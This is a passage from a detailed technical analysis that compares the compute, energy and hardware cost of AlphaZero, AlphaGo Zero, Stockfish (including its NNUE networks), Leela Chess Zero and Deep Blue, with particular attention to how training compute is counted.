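| Energy, whole server | 0.84 to 1.04 times as much | 10 to 36 times less |
| Hardware cost, invented prices | 0.85 to 1.6 times as much | 6 to 35 times less |

AlphaZero and Stockfish were close on energy and money at equal time, but the adjustment puts AlphaZero ahead on both. Even at the rated power of the whole server, the figure least favourable to AlphaZero, it would be 6 to 18 times ahead on energy. AlphaZero still needs more operations than Stockfish needs instructions.

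The factor of 10 to 30 might differ if Stockfish had received more time instead of AlphaZero receiving less. AlphaZero scored 57 percent in the main 2018 match, a lead of about 52 Elo points. It lost that lead over 3.3 to 4.9 halvings of its time, an average of 11 to 16 points per halving. Silver and colleagues found in 2017 that Stockfish gained less from extra time than AlphaZero did, so Stockfish might need more than 10 to 30 times as long to catch up.

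Under Laskos's rule for Houdini, however, Stockfish would need only about three times as long. The rule gives 34 points per doubling at 60 million positions per second and about 195 seconds per move, the average if Stockfish uses all its time in a 60-move game. But Laskos measured games between copies of one engine at up to 8 million positions per move, more than a thousand times fewer than Stockfish searched in this match, so the direct tests with reduced time are better evidence.

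## Training AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero: which computation is counted

The AlphaZero totals so far cover only play with the finished network. DeepMind used 5,064 TPUs to produce that network, more than a thousand times as many as the program used in a match. Estimates of the training computation can differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on whether they include all of these chips or only 64 of them.

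### Two kinds of work in one run

Silver and colleagues started with a network with random weights and gave the program only the rules. The program played games against itself on 5,000 first-generation TPUs. Before each move, it ran a search of 800 simulations and chose a move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. It stored the position, the visit counts and, once the game ended, the result.

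Meanwhile, 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the network's weights. Each adjustment, called a gradient update, used 4,096 stored positions to bring the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search and its value estimates closer to the game results. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can keep learning from it. The self-play chips always used the latest weights.

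The chess run took nine hours, 700,000 updates and 44 million games. At one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. With 5,000 chips, those four hours amount to 20,000 chip-hours, which would take a single chip more than two years.

### Gradient updates

The updates used each position in a forward pass, which is an ordinary evaluation, and a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Epoch AI counts a backward pass as two forward passes. With about 3.0 billion operations per evaluation:

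700,000 × 4,096 = 2.87 billion positions

2.87 billion × 3 × 3.0 billion = 2.6 × 10^19 operations

The hardware gives a check, though it is unclear what one second-generation TPU means. A single chip has a peak rate of 45 trillion FLOP per second, but Google mounts four of them on a module with a peak of 180 trillion. Over nine hours (32,400 seconds), the two readings give:

64 × 45 trillion × 32,400 = 9.3 × 10^19 operations

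64 × 180 trillion × 32,400 = 3.7 × 10^20 operations

"64 TPUs" probably means 64 chips rather than 64 modules. The updates would have used 28 percent of the peak with 64 chips and 7 percent with 64 modules, and the first figure is close to the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical. The Go run also supports 64 chips. It had the same number of updates but took 34 hours, and one evaluation by the same network takes about 16.2 billion operations on the larger board, so the updates would have used 39 percent of the peak for 64 chips.

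### Self-play

Counting the operations in self-play requires the average length of a game, which Silver and colleagues don't report. *Data*, a page about the chess program ChessCoach, which copies AlphaZero's schedule of updates, estimates 135 positions per game:

44 million × 135 × 800 × 3.0 billion = 1.4 × 10^22 operations

This figure is suspiciously high. At 92 trillion operations per second each, 5,000 first-generation TPUs can do at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations in nine hours. To reach this figure, they would have had to run at 96 percent of their peak, compared with 65 percent in the 2017 match.

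The thinking times allow a better estimate. A chess move in self-play took 40 milliseconds, and 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds is 20,000 per second. That is exactly a quarter of the speed of the four-TPU machine in the match. The same is true of AlphaZero's runs in Go and shogi (Japanese chess), so apparently one TPU handled each move. In nine hours the 5,000 TPUs could then make:

5,000 × 32,400 ÷ 0.04 = 4.05 billion moves, or 92 per game

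44 million × 92 × 800 × 3.0 billion = 9.7 × 10^21 operations

The games may have been shorter than 135 positions, or the program may have kept part of its search tree from one move to the next and so needed fewer than 800 new evaluations per move. Either way, self-play took about 10^22 operations, 380 to 550 times as many as the gradient updates took.

The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the cost of an evaluation cancels out:

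ratio = (positions generated × 800) ÷ (positions trained on × 3)

Self-play generated 4 to 6 billion positions at 800 evaluations each. Training used 2.87 billion, at the equivalent of three evaluations each.

The gap between self-play and the network updates looks smaller when counted in hardware instead of operations. Self-play used 78 times as many chips as the updates and had about 160 times the peak rate, or 40 times if the 64 TPUs used for the updates were modules rather than single chips.

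The compute AlphaZero used to learn chess has to include self-play, because nobody had those games beforehand and the claim that it learned from the rules alone depends on its having generated them. There is still a reasonable argument for counting only the network updates. When researchers train a network on human games, they don't count the effort of the people who played them, and leaving out self-play treats AlphaZero's games as data in the same way. Counting only the updates also gives the compute needed to train a second network on the stored games, which would be a few hundred times less than the first network needed.

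### How many TPUs AlphaGo Zero used

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go in much the same way. DeepMind trained it once for three days, with a network about the size of AlphaZero's, and once for 40 days, with twice as many layers. It didn't publish the number of self-play machines, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, works it out for the three-day run from the number of games, an assumed 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move:

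4.9 million × 211 × 0.4 = 414 million seconds

414 million ÷ 259,200 seconds in three days = about 1,595 machines

The post assumes four TPUs per machine, for a total of 6,380 TPUs. Another blog post, *AlphaGo Zero*, does nearly the same calculation with 250 moves per game but assigns one TPU to each move. It gets about 2,000 TPUs and adds that Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, confirmed the number.

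The lower count is more convincing. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs in its match against AlphaZero, and the first post may have applied that number to self-play. AlphaZero's self-play apparently used one TPU per move. At AlphaZero's speed in Go, one TPU does 1,600 evaluations in 0.4 seconds, twice the 800 that AlphaZero used, whereas four would do 6,400.

With one TPU per move, the three-day run took 115,000 TPU-hours of self-play. For the 40-day run, the first post counts 29 million games and doubles the time per move, because the network had twice as many layers:

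29 million × 211 × 0.8 = 4.9 billion seconds, or 1.36 million TPU-hours

One TPU running AlphaZero's Go network did 4,000 evaluations, or about 65 trillion operations, per second. At that rate, the three-day run took 2.7 × 10^22 operations and the 40-day run took 3.2 × 10^23.

### Epoch AI's entries

The table that Epoch AI had online in August 2026 lists 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaZero. It doesn't show how Epoch AI arrived at the figure, but one calculation matches it closely:

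64 × 180 trillion × 32,400 seconds × 30% = 1.1 × 10^20

This would be an estimate for the updates alone that counts each of the 64 TPUs as a four-chip module, and it would be about four times the direct count of 2.6 × 10^19. The agreement doesn't prove that Epoch AI calculated the figure this way, but the figure can't include self-play, because the 5,000 self-play chips could do 1.1 × 10^20 operations in four minutes at their peak rate. The same row lists 5,064 chips, so dividing its compute by its chip count would give a meaningless figure for the work per chip.

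Epoch AI's entries for two Go programs have changed far more. The Epoch AI report *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, each using over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. An Epoch AI table from 2025 or later, *Compute-intensive models*, still listed AlphaGo Zero at 3.41 × 10^23 FLOP. The August 2026 table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

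The old figure for AlphaGo Zero included self-play. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* multiply 29 million games by 211 moves per game and 0.8 seconds per move, as the blog post does. Their total is within 8 percent of the 3.2 × 10^23 estimated above for one TPU per move.

The new figure is 525 times smaller and looks like gradient updates. An evaluation by the 40-day network costs about 32 billion operations, so 6.5 × 10^20 operations would be enough to train on:

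6.5 × 10^20 ÷ (3 × 32.4 billion) = 6.7 billion positions

Self-play generated about 6.1 billion positions in that run, so the new figure corresponds to training on each position roughly once. That is a plausible amount of training, but far too little computation to include playing 29 million games with a search before every move.

The reason for the revision is unconfirmed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists updates in June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions the Go programs. Epoch AI's guide to its estimates defines training compute as a total that includes pretraining and any pretrained model used as a component. The guide has no rule for data that a program generates for itself.

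The revision also changes the history that people draw from these tables. In the 2024 report, game-playing programs passed 10^23 FLOP first, and the next model of that size was Meena, a language model from 2020. In the newer table, the first entry above that level is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, from October 2019. AlphaGo Zero now has about a third of the compute listed for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The two entries may not count the same parts of the computation, so this doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero took less compute to train.

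### Did AlphaZero need eight times less compute?

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero needed about 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero. Both programs learned Go, so that is the natural game for comparing them. AlphaZero's Go run used 5,000 TPUs for 34 hours, or 170,000 TPU-hours. The table shows AlphaGo Zero's total divided by AlphaZero's for different choices of which computation to count.

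| What the total includes | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 40-day run, one TPU per move | 1.36 million TPU-hours | 170,000 | 8.0 |
| Self-play, 40-day run, four TPUs per move | 5.4 million TPU-hours | 170,000 | 32 |
| Self-play, 3-day run, one TPU per move | 115,000 TPU-hours | 170,000 | 0.7 |
| Self-play, 3-day run, four TPUs per move | 459,000 TPU-hours | 170,000 | 2.7 |
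| Epoch AI's August 2026 entries | 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^20 | 5.9 |
| Elapsed time, 40-day run | 960 hours | 34 | 28 |

The first row reproduces the eightfold saving almost exactly, but it compares two complete runs, so the saving is an efficiency gain only if both programs ended up equally strong. AlphaZero's win, by 60 games to 40, was against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues write that they did not try to reproduce the much longer training of the final version. AlphaZero used about 1.5 times as much self-play as the three-day version and finished about 70 Elo points stronger.

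Combining the old and new Epoch AI entries would give the most misleading ratio, an apparent 3,100-fold gain, because the 3.41 × 10^23 for AlphaGo Zero includes self-play and the 1.1 × 10^20 for AlphaZero doesn't.

A comparison at equal strength is possible at the level of AlphaGo Lee. AlphaZero passed it after 8 hours, and AlphaGo Zero, according to *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, after 36:

AlphaGo Zero: 36 hours × 1,595 TPUs = 57,000 TPU-hours

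AlphaZero: 8 hours × 5,000 TPUs = 40,000 TPU-hours

The gain is 1.4-fold, or 1.8-fold if AlphaGo Zero used 2,000 TPUs. Even with four TPUs per move, it would be 5.7-fold. This comparison also has weaknesses, because AlphaGo Lee is well below the final strength of either program, and an algorithm that is slower at first can be more efficient later. But it holds strength constant, and it doesn't support an eightfold gain.

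A small gain is also plausible because the method changed so little. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won by a margin of 55 percent. AlphaZero skipped these test games. But AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry of the Go board to turn every position into eight training examples, which AlphaZero didn't do because chess and shogi don't have the same symmetry.

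### Energy and rent

Epoch AI's power formula uses a multiplier of 1.82 for the servers and, for 2017, about 1.15 for the building. At a first-generation TPU's rated power of 75 watts, self-play drew:

5,000 × 75 × 1.82 × 1.15 = 785 kilowatts

At that power, nine hours of self-play in chess would use 7.1 megawatt-hours. Jouppi and colleagues measured 384 watts for a server with four TPUs. At that rate, 1,250 such servers would use 5.0 megawatt-hours over the same period, including the same factor for the building, which is close to the first estimate.

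The 64 training chips add little to the total energy. If each drew 250 watts, an invented figure, they would add 0.3 megawatt-hours. Self-play would then have used 17 to 24 times as much energy as the updates, although it took several hundred times as many operations. The second-generation training chips were probably doing floating-point arithmetic at low utilisation, which takes more energy per operation than the 8-bit integer arithmetic used in self-play.

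*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, the usual source for the price of training, estimates that repeating the runs would cost $3.0 million for three days and $35.4 million for 40 days. It multiplies the TPU-hours of AlphaGo Zero's self-play by a March 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, without naming the TPU generation. The price is presumably for the second generation, because Google kept the first for its own data centres. The estimate assumes four TPUs per move. With one, the costs fall to $0.75 million and $8.8 million.

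The table applies the $6.50 and Epoch AI's power formula to self-play in all four runs, with one TPU per move.

| Run | TPU-hours | Energy, megawatt-hours | Rent at $6.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 45,000 | 7.1 | $290,000 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 170,000 | 27 | $1.1 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 115,000 | 18 | $750,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1.36 million | 213 | $8.8 million |

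The last column treats a rented TPU as equal to a first-generation chip. If $6.50 rented a whole module with a peak of 180 trillion FLOP per second, about half as many modules as original chips would provide the same peak, and AlphaZero's chess run would cost $150,000. The totals also exclude researchers' salaries, as noted in the blog post.

### Spreading the training over games

Training happens once, so the computation it adds to each game depends on how many games the program plays. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero used a four-TPU machine for one hour in a game where it made 60 moves. Self-play during training used 5,000 TPUs, equivalent to 1,250 such machines, for nine hours, or 11,250 machine-hours. Spread over the 100 games of the match, self-play adds about 112 machine-hours to the one machine-hour used in a 60-move game.

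Training used far more energy than AlphaZero saves in a single match. At equal strength, Stockfish needs 10 to 36 times as much energy as AlphaZero, so AlphaZero saves about 0.4 kilowatt-hours for every hour that Stockfish's server runs. Self-play used 4,320 kilowatt-hours at the servers, excluding cooling. AlphaZero would have to play about 10,000 one-hour games to save that much.

Computing used in training and in play can also substitute for each other, since a better network needs less search. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 training updates, when both had one second per move. The finished program, after 700,000 updates, was about as strong as Stockfish when it had a tenth to a thirtieth of Stockfish's time. If the 2018 program had the same training, 2.3 times as much training reduced the computing needed in play by a factor of 10 to 30.

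The real exchange rate is probably less favourable. The reduced-time tests still allowed much more time per move than the one-second games, and AlphaZero gains more from long thinking times than Stockfish does. In these slower games, the network might already have been ahead after 300,000 updates. If so, the calculation attributes to later training an advantage the network already had.

### What corresponds to training for Deep Blue and Stockfish

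Epoch AI's table includes Deep Blue but leaves its training compute blank. Deep Blue had no training run like AlphaZero's. People chose most of its chess knowledge and built it into the chips, and their work can't be measured in operations. They also used computers to design the chips and test the program, but the Deep Blue sources used here don't give the total compute for this.

In a generous hypothetical case where IBM ran the complete Deep Blue machine on test games for a whole year, at 2 trillion instruction equivalents per second, Deep Blue's preparation would have used 6.3 × 10^19 instruction equivalents. That is more than twice the number of operations in AlphaZero's gradient updates, but about 1/150 of the number in its self-play. Whether Deep Blue's preparation used more computation than AlphaZero's would again depend on whether self-play is counted.

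Stockfish has a closer equivalent to self-play training. Silver and colleagues describe its evaluation weights as the product of manual and automatic tuning. Its developers also test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other on volunteers' computers. These games serve part of the purpose of self-play because their results determine which changes are kept, although people propose the changes. Chess programs can also use endgame tablebases, which store the best move in every position with up to six or seven pieces and must also be computed in advance.

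Without a total for this testing, one can still calculate how much of it would equal AlphaZero's self-play. The answer depends on the unit:

- **Energy:** Jouppi and colleagues' 36-core server drew 455 watts, or 12.6 per core. At that rate, 4,320 kilowatt-hours would run one core for 39 years.
- **Imitating the TPUs:** At 63 8-bit operations per cycle and 2.2 GHz, one core would need about 2,200 years for 9.7 × 10^21 operations.
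- **Operations against instructions:** At one to two instructions per cycle, one core would need 70,000 to 140,000 years to execute as many instructions as the TPUs did operations.

The energy threshold of 39 core-years is low, since a thousand volunteered cores would reach it in two weeks. If the testing behind Stockfish 8 used more than that, training AlphaZero took less energy than testing Stockfish, even with all of AlphaZero's self-play included.

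Stockfish's testing total would include the changes that failed, whereas the AlphaZero figures cover only the final run. Silver and colleagues also report trying a different way of encoding moves in chess and shogi, which trained slightly more slowly and ended with almost the same result. If that chess experiment was a full-length run on the same hardware, counting it would double the 45,000 TPU-hours. AlphaZero also reused search settings that DeepMind had tuned for AlphaGo Zero, so some of the computing behind it took place before its own training began.

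## Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero since 2020: neural networks on CPUs and GPUs

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that evaluates positions and is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's main rival, Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that runs large networks on graphics cards. One Leela evaluation takes roughly 270,000 times as many operations as one Stockfish evaluation.

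Stockfish uses a type of neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, programmers first used it in shogi. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the gain over the handcrafted evaluation at around 80 Elo points, without an expensive graphics card.

### How NNUE saves work

The network's inputs are yes-or-no features, each of which combines the position of a king with that of another piece, for example "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) counts 41,024 of them for each player in the first version:

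64 king squares × (10 piece types × 64 squares + 1 spare) = 41,024

At most 30 of these features are on at a time, because a position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer stores 256 weights for each feature. Because each input is 0 or 1, the layer only has to add up the weights of the features that are on, without any multiplication.

The program keeps the resulting sums, called the accumulator, from one position to the next. If a knight moves, the program subtracts the 256 weights for the old square and adds the 256 for the new one, once from each player's point of view. A king move takes more computation because it changes every feature tied to that king. Newer versions reduce this computation by storing accumulators for earlier king positions and updating only the differences.

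The remaining layers must run in full for each evaluation, but they are small. *Stockfish NNUE* gives their sizes in 2020 as 512 × 32, 32 × 32 and 32 × 1, which total 17,440 multiply-adds. The accumulator holds 16-bit integers, and the later layers mostly multiply 8-bit integers.

### Operations per evaluation

Later networks were much wider. Before Stockfish's redesign in late 2025, its main network had 3,072 sums per player, followed by layers of 15 and 32 values, according to its source code. The network's features include the kings, and mirroring the board halves the number of king squares. The Chessprogramming wiki lists 45,056 features per player without mirroring, so the mirrored version has 22,528.

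The program multiplies the sums in pairs, which leaves 1,536 values per player, or 3,072 in all, as inputs to the next layer. That layer has 16 outputs, one of which goes straight to the final score. The program passes the other 15 and their squares to the following layer, which therefore has 30 inputs.

Many of the 3,072 values are zero, and the program skips them. In recent networks, over 60 percent of the values are zero, according to a Stockfish developer's note in *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) on Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions. The table assumes 60 percent for the older network too, and counts a multiply-add as two operations.

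| Part of the network | Full pass over every input | First layer rebuilt for 32 pieces | First layer updated for one quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 276.8 million | 196,600 | 12,300 |
| Multiplying in pairs | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Next layer, 3,072 × 16 | 98,300 | 39,300 | 39,300 |
| Last two layers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 276.9 million | 241,000 | 56,700 |

Counting the full network would overstate the work by a factor of almost 5,000. A capture changes three features instead of two and adds only about 6,100 operations. The network's FLOP count would be zero, because all of its weights and sums are integers.

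An evaluation takes far fewer instructions than operations. A processor with 512-bit vector instructions can add 32 of the 16-bit values at once, so the 12,300 additions take 384 instructions. Newer processors can also do 64 of the 8-bit multiply-adds in one instruction, so the next layer takes about 310. The arithmetic for one evaluation therefore takes at least about 700 instructions, not counting those that load the weights and find the non-zero values.

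A node can take less compute than an evaluation because Stockfish reuses stored scores for some positions and doesn't evaluate positions in which the king is in check. The table leaves out the instructions Stockfish uses to generate moves and manage the search.

### The network in Stockfish 19

The current release has a different first layer. A code change reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) added threat features, which record that a piece on one square attacks a piece on another. One move can switch many of these on and off. Moving a bishop, for example, can change which pieces it attacks, which pieces attack it, and which lines are open to other pieces.

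The developers have been trimming this cost. They removed threats against kings in February 2026, which saved about 0.8 feature updates each time the program updated an accumulator, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). Stockfish's announcement of version 19 says that its network drops redundant threat features and adds features for pairs of pawns. The announcement gives no layer sizes, so an operation count needs a formula with the width left open:

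operations = 2 × c × w + w + 32 × w × (1 − z) + 2,000

Here w is the number of sums per player, c is the number of features that change for each player, and z is the share of zeros. The older network had w = 3,072 and c = 2. If threats raised c to 12, an invented figure, an evaluation at the old width would take about 118,000 operations. If the developers had also narrowed the layer to 1,024 to offset the extra updates, it would take about 41,000. The older network's 57,000 lies between these figures, so it is a usable estimate for Stockfish 19 to within a factor of about two.

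Until version 19, Stockfish also had a smaller second network for positions in which one side was far ahead in material, so evaluations within a single search took different amounts of compute. The developer who removed it measured a 2.5 percent loss of speed, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026). He suspected that the small network's less accurate evaluations had been weakening the engine's play.

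A test from August 2026 shows how the choice of unit can change a decision about such a network. A new way of training produced a network with only 50 to 52 percent zeros, which by the formula adds about 16 percent to the arithmetic of an evaluation at the older width. In 376,800 fast games at equal time, the new network scored about 0.6 Elo points worse than the old one. But it scored about 3.6 points better over 22,812 games in which the engines' clocks counted nodes instead of seconds, and about 1.7 points better at the longest time limits. The developers adopted it.

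### Leela's network

AlphaZero's network was convolutional and took about 3 billion operations per evaluation. Leela's developers have since moved to transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each layer of a transformer can relate any two squares, not only neighbouring ones. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that the benefit of using a transformer depends heavily on how the network represents the squares' positions.

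*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a Leela network called BT4 that has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares by 1,024 numbers. Each layer has two main parts:

- **Attention:** The layer turns each square's numbers into a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key, which gives a weight for each pair of squares, and then mixes the values according to those weights. It does this in 32 parallel "heads", each with its own share of the numbers.
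- **Multi-layer perceptron:** The layer expands each square's numbers from 1,024 to 1,536 and reduces them to 1,024 again.

Another module, Geometric Attention Bias, uses the whole board to calculate how much to raise or lower the weight of each pair of squares. It produces 64 × 64 values for each of the 32 heads, or 131,072 per layer. The count below assumes that the module calculates each value from 256 numbers.

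| Part of the network | Multiply-adds per layer | Operations in 15 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and output | 64 × 4 × 1,024 × 1,024 | 8.05 billion |
| Comparing squares and mixing values | 2 × 64 × 64 × 1,024 | 0.25 billion |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 64 × 2 × 1,024 × 1,536 | 6.04 billion |
| Geometric Attention Bias | 131,072 × 256 | 1.01 billion |
| Total | | 15.35 billion |

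The total is a minimum because it omits the input stage, the output heads and the earlier steps of the bias module. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a Leela transformer with 191 million parameters, which is probably the same network. The attention and perceptron matrices account for 110 million of those parameters. If the network uses each of the remaining 81 million once per evaluation, they add about 0.2 billion operations. If it uses each of them once for every square, they add 10 billion, but that is unlikely because the bias module works from a compressed summary of the board.

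One BT4 evaluation therefore takes about five times as many operations as one of AlphaZero's. The number of operations differs for Leela's other networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies one with 15 layers, 768 numbers per square and 24 heads. If its other parts have the same proportions as BT4's, an evaluation takes about 9 billion operations, so changing only the network file can change the number of operations per Leela node by a factor of 1.7.

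### Evaluations per second on a graphics card

Leela usually runs its network in 16-bit floating point on recent Nvidia cards, so FLOP is the right unit. Nvidia rates the GeForce RTX 5090, its top consumer card of 2025, at about 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second if the running totals also have 16 bits. With 32-bit totals, the rate is half that. The upper limit for BT4 is:

419 trillion ÷ 15.35 billion = about 27,300 evaluations per second

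The card would do about 13,600 evaluations per second at 50 percent utilisation and about 8,200 at 30 percent. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical range for training, but a search may achieve lower utilisation, so the calculated speed of 13,600 is on the optimistic side.

As with AlphaZero's TPUs, such speeds depend on evaluating positions in batches. The network's 191 million weights take up 382 megabytes at 16 bits each, and the card can read about 1.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory. Each pass has to read all the weights, which takes at least 0.21 milliseconds however few positions it covers, so a search that sent positions one at a time would get at most about 4,700 evaluations per second. With about six or more positions per pass, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. In practice the batches need to be much larger, because a few positions leave many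 of the card's thousands of arithmetic units idle.

While a batch is filling, Leela temporarily gives lower priority to positions already awaiting evaluation, so that the next simulation explores other positions. Larger batches increase the number of evaluations per second but tend to make each one less useful.

Cached results have the opposite effect on the count, because Leela can reuse a stored evaluation and still count a node. If 20 percent of nodes needed no new evaluation, 13,600 evaluations per second would appear as 17,000 nodes per second. Multiplying 17,000 by 15.35 billion would then overstate the computation by a quarter.

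### The Leela ratio

Engine testers often want to know whether a GPU and a CPU make a fair match. One convention is the Leela ratio:

Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's nodes per second ÷ Stockfish's nodes per second

The 875 is Stockfish's speed divided by AlphaZero's in their 2017 match. A ratio of 1 means that Leela is as fast relative to Stockfish as AlphaZero was then, and a ratio of 2 means that its relative speed is twice AlphaZero's.

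The reference point reproduced the conditions of a famous result and was not a fair match by any measure of energy or cost. DeepMind's second match would have given a different constant. The speeds in that match differed by a factor of 1,000, which gives a Leela ratio of 0.875, although the two machines used about the same energy.

The ratio also changes when the software does. On the same card and at the same utilisation, a network with AlphaZero's 3 billion operations would run about five times as fast as BT4, making the Leela ratio about five times as high. When the removal of the small network slowed Stockfish by 2.5 percent, the ratio rose by 2.6 percent on unchanged hardware. Leela ratios are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same two networks and versions, and the same rule for counting cached positions.

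Multiplying the ratio by 15.35 ÷ 3.0, or about 5.1, corrects for the size of Leela's network. A similar correction for Stockfish would need a common unit for Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and NNUE's integer arithmetic. The most practical choice would be the speed of a particular computer.

### One graphics card against one processor

Stockfish's speed depends heavily on the machine. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) lists 574,000 positions per second for a September 2026 development version on a test computer, while the announcement of Stockfish 18 mentions over 500 million on "the highest-end hardware", almost 900 times as many.

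The announcement doesn't include hardware details, but a server with two AMD EPYC 9965 processors is a reasonable assumption. Each has 192 cores with a base clock of 2.25 GHz, so the pair runs at least 864 billion cycles per second. At 500 million positions per second, that is about 1,700 cycles per position, close to Stockfish 8's 1,600 in 2018. One processor would search 250 million positions per second.

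The table compares that processor with one RTX 5090, using the manufacturers' power ratings and launch prices. Both speeds are estimates, and Stockfish's operation count is based on an assumed 56,700 operations per position.

| | Leela, one RTX 5090 | Stockfish, one EPYC 9965 | Leela ÷ Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 13,600 | 250 million | 1/18,000 |
| Operations per second | 209 trillion, floating-point | 14 trillion, integer | 15 |
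| Rated power | 575 watts | 500 watts | 1.15 |
| Energy per position | 42 millijoules | 2 microjoules | 21,000 |
| Launch price | $1,999 | $14,813 | 0.13 |
| Purchase cost per hour over four years | 6 cents | 42 cents | 0.13 |

The Leela ratio for this pair is 0.05, or about 0.24 after the correction for network size. This suggests that Leela has far too little hardware, although the card draws slightly more power than the processor. To reach an uncorrected ratio of 1, Leela would need 21 cards, which would draw 12 kilowatts and cost $42,000.

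The gap in operations, a factor of 15, is much smaller than in 2018, when AlphaZero did about 1,000 to 2,000 operations for every instruction Stockfish executed. Most of the change comes from counting Stockfish's arithmetic operations this time instead of its instructions. The factor becomes 7 if a Stockfish 19 evaluation takes 118,000 operations, and 20 if it takes 41,000. The card uses only 2.7 picojoules per 16-bit floating-point operation, while the processor uses about 35 per 8-bit integer operation, even though the floating-point arithmetic itself needs more energy. The processor spends much of its energy on work other than arithmetic.

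The price comparison overstates the card's advantage. The EPYC is a server processor sold to businesses, while the RTX 5090 is a consumer product that has often sold for more than its launch price, and each needs a host computer. If each host cost $2,000 and drew 150 watts, both invented figures, the card-to-processor price ratio would rise from 0.13 to 0.24, while the power ratio would hardly change, at 1.12. For rented hardware, the two engines break even when the card costs as much per hour as 192 cores. At an invented price of one cent per core-hour, Leela is cheaper if the card rents for less than $1.92 an hour.

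These ratios don't predict which engine would win. *Chessformer* reports that Leela, using its new transformer, won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played. Stockfish's developers claim that their engine consistently takes first place in championships. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the engine they favour, and tournament results also depend on how much hardware the organisers give each side.

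Stockfish's own costs also include some of Leela's computation. According to its developers, version 18 drew on over 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations for training. For version 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions. If Leela evaluated each position once with a network the size of BT4, 100 billion positions would take:

100 billion × 15.35 billion = 1.5 × 10^21 operations

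That is about a seventh of the computation in AlphaZero's self-play for chess. One RTX 5090 running 13,600 evaluations per second would take 85 days to do it and use about 1,200 kilowatt-hours. A comparison that counts only the processor used during a game omits this computation, even though Stockfish's small network is accurate partly because of a large network that ran on GPUs.

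## How much the choice of unit changes the measured efficiency gain

Each cell in the table below gives an amount per second and then per move, except that costs are per hour and then per move. R marks a figure reported by a source, and D marks one calculated from reported figures, sometimes with an assumption such as utilisation. U marks an unknown, including any figure that relied on an invented wattage or price. Costs spread the purchase price over four years of continuous use. A move takes three minutes, except that Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level stops after 83,000 nodes.

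| System | Nodes | Operations | Energy, joules | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million R; 22.7 billion D | 1.3 trillion instruction equivalents D; 227 trillion D | 480 D; 86,400 D (chess chips only) | up to $143 D; up to $7.13 D |
| Deep Junior, 2003 | 3.5 million D; 630 million D | 15 billion instructions R; 2.7 trillion D | U; U | U; U |
| Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level, 500 MHz Pentium III | 127,000 R; 83,000 D | 305 million instructions D; 199 million D | U; U | up to 2.9 cents D; up to 0.0005 cents D |
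| Stockfish 8, 2018 match | 60 million R; 10.8 billion D | 97–194 billion instructions D; 17–35 trillion D | 455 D; 81,900 D | U; U |
| AlphaZero, 2018 match | 60,000 R; 10.8 million D | 180 trillion integer operations D; 32,400 trillion D | 384–472 D; 69,000–85,000 D | U; U |
| Stockfish with NNUE, EPYC 9965 | 250 million D; 45 billion D | 14 trillion integer operations D; 2,550 trillion D | 500 R; 90,000 D | 42 cents D; 2.1 cents D |
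| Leela, RTX 5090 | 13,600 D; 2.4 million D | 209 trillion FLOP D; 37,600 trillion D | 575 R; 103,500 D | 6 cents D; 0.3 cents D |

The operations column mixes instructions, integer operations and FLOP, so its rows are not directly comparable. The energy column is surprisingly uniform. Five systems used between 69,000 and 103,500 joules on a three-minute move, although they searched between 2.4 million and 45 billion nodes. Some of this uniformity is coincidence, since Deep Blue's figure leaves out its host computer.

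### Deep Blue against Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level

Most of these systems differ greatly in strength, so dividing one row by another doesn't give an efficiency gain. The exception is Deep Blue and the slowed-down Stockfish 8, which both played at about Kasparov's level. In nodes per move, the gain is:

22.7 billion ÷ 83,000 = 273,000

For instructions, Deep Blue gets 10,000 per position and Stockfish 2,400, the middle of the range estimated for the 2018 match:

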